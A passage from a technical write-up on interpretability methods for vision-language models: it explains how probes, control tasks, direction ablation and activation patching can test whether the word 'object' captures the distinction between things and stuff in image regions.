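The wording of the prompt also affects the measurement. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) reworded a safety question in 15 ways without changing the task. The standard deviation of the scores for a single input was typically 0.16 to 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging the 15 scores gave better probabilities than the best single wording in 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Averaging over just three wordings gave a good part of the improvement.

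### Train a probe and hold out whole categories

Even if a model's use of "object" excludes guns, its image vectors may still distinguish guns from stuff. To test this with a probe, researchers can freeze the model, collect its vectors for the image regions, and train a linear classifier to separate things from stuff.

The test needs some categories that are absent from the training set. If the probe learns from mugs, chairs, sky and grass, testing it on new pictures of mugs shows only that it recognises mugs, so it should also be tested on guns and water to see whether it has learned something more general. The held-out categories should include stuff, such as water, as well as things, such as guns, because the probe might otherwise learn that blue and green mean "not an object".

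A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on whether the test words were in its training data. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a language-model probe that classified whether one word was a broader term for another. Its accuracy was above 90% when only the broad word was missing from the probe's training data, but below 60%, close to chance, when both words were missing.

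Varying how many categories the probe learns from is also useful. Xu and colleagues did something similar when training their text-answering systems, withholding a broad label for between 10% and 100% of its members. A system might learn "bird" from pictures of crows, for example, but never from pictures of parrots. If a probe for "object" has to learn from 18 of 20 categories before it recognises guns, the vectors probably encode the general distinction only weakly.

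A probe can also succeed by memorising its training categories. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this with random labels. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from a language model's vectors, then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which every distinct word had a random part of speech. A probe can learn the random labels only by memorising the label for each word. They call the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task selectivity.

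| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task but was far better at memorising, which is a good reason to start with a linear probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, still presents control tasks as the way to check whether a probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity.

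A control for "object" might assign labels to categories at random, such as 1 for teddy bears and sky and 0 for mugs and grass. Researchers could train control probes on many such assignments and test them on new pictures of the same categories. Memorising the labels can't help on held-out categories. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes the same point about word sequences that don't overlap between training and test. A control probe would therefore score at chance on a held-out category such as guns, however much it had memorised, so the control and the held-out test have to be separate checks.

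Random labels can also test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether its probes relied on a step's position in a chain of reasoning. One control shuffled the labels among steps at the same position, so a control probe could learn only how often steps at each position succeeded. To test for region size in the same way, a researcher can sort the regions into size bands, shuffle the "thing" and "stuff" labels within each band, and train a control probe on the shuffled labels. If the control probe gets nearly the same AUC as the real probe, the real probe may be detecting size.

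Selectivity is not always a fair way to rank probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, so selectivity would have ranked it last among the probes tested. Other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. An encoder that separates categories very cleanly might cause a similar problem, because it would make even random labels for those categories easy to learn.

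### Change the vectors to see what the model uses

A probe can find information that the model does not use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors of the objects' patches, but swapping those vectors did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, swapping the vectors did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

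To test whether a model uses a direction the probe has found, remove that direction from the region's vector:

x′ = x − (x·d)d,

where d is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. In a contrastive model, doing this at the final layer adds very little. It changes the dot product with the text vector t by exactly −(x·d)(d·t), so the result depends on how closely the probe's direction lines up with the word's vector, which one can calculate without any intervention. The experiment is more informative at an earlier layer, where later layers can respond to the change.

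As with switching off a sparse autoencoder feature, the change should affect "object" but not "mug". *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) shows that CLIP's vectors allow at least some changes of this kind. Subtracting the parts of an image vector that stood for individual concepts reduced a probe's accuracy at recognising those concepts from 0.94 to 0.05, but its accuracy at recognising whole objects only from 0.96 to 0.85. But subtracting the parts for whole objects destroyed both abilities. Removing "object" might similarly damage "mug", so it is important to test both words.

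Every intervention also needs a control of the same size. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced a random 8% of the patches in LLaVA-1.5-7B, its recognition rate fell by 1.5 points, compared with 38.7 points when they replaced the patches that showed the object. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) similarly compares corrupting the positions where its probes did well with corrupting an equivalent set of random positions.

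In a text-answering model, one can also copy information from one run into another. Take a photograph of a mug on grass and a version with the mug erased, and ask of both, "Is there an object on the grass?" Then copy the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between positions) from the run with the mug into the run without it. Schaumlöffel and colleagues measure the effect as

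MF = (P_base − P_patched) / (P_base − P_source),

where P is the perplexity of the correct answer, which is lower when the model gives that answer a higher probability. If perplexity is 5 without the mug, 2 with it, and 2.6 after the copy, MF is 2.4/3, or 0.8, so this head restores 80% of the difference. A yes-or-no question is acceptable here because any general bias towards "yes" affects both pictures.

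One could then repeat the experiment with "Is there a mug on the grass?" If the same heads matter for both questions, the model may be working out "object" from "mug". In LLaVA, the ten most important heads for recognising an object and the ten for locating it had only two in common, so the method can tell some tasks apart.

Researchers can also switch off sparse autoencoder features, but switching off one is often not enough. In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) warn that a concept can reappear through a related feature, and they group features that are active for the same words before switching them off. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) provides open software for such experiments, which can read and change the internal vectors of more than 75 vision models.

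### When the methods disagree

The scores a model gives the word "object" show its scope, meaning which image regions it covers. A probe shows what the vectors contain, and an intervention shows what affects the output, so none of the three methods can replace another. Hierarchical Angular Separation compares concepts with one another, and In-Subtree Probability evaluates what an image generator draws, so neither measures which regions a word covers.

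| "Object" separates things from stuff | Probe separates them | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The word works overall | Look for categories with low acceptance |
| No | Yes | The word has a poor link to the information | Try other wordings, or average the vectors of many narrow names |
| Yes | No | The probe had too few training categories, or overfitted | Add categories and simplify the probe |
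| No | No | The region vectors are poor, or the encoder lacks the distinction | Test a narrow word such as "mug" on the same regions |

The problem in the third row is almost certainly the probe. The word's score is a linear function of the region's vector, so a linear probe could in principle copy it and do equally well.

The second row is the most likely outcome for "object", judging by how often the word fails even though the model represents the right region. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) found a large gap between what a model represents and what it answers for narrow categories. For dog breeds and bird species, probes on LLaVA-1.5's image encoder were right 92.1% of the time and probes after the projector 88.0%, but the model's written answers were right only 27.3% of the time. For everyday categories, the written answers were nearly as good as the probes.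 The researchers attribute the gap to the training that joins the image encoder to the language model, which included very few examples of narrow categories.

When "object" misses one category, such as guns, checking how that category's images cluster can help show why. Sebastian and colleagues measured two properties of CLIP separately: how tightly a category's pictures cluster, and how close the category's name is to the centre of that cluster. The two were almost uncorrelated in three collections of historical photographs. In all three, CLIP retrieved pictures poorly when they clustered tightly but the name was far from the centre. If image regions showing guns form a tight cluster that is close to "gun" and far from "object", the problem is probably the placement of "object" rather than the image encoder. If those regions are scattered, better wording is unlikely to help much.

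Sometimes a probe finds the distinction, but removing the direction it found leaves the model's answers unchanged. The model may not use the information, or it may store a second copy elsewhere. Removing the direction from several layers at once, or removing a group of related features, can help distinguish these cases. If the answers still don't change, the safest conclusion is that the probe found a real property of the vectors that has no demonstrated role in how the model uses the word "object".
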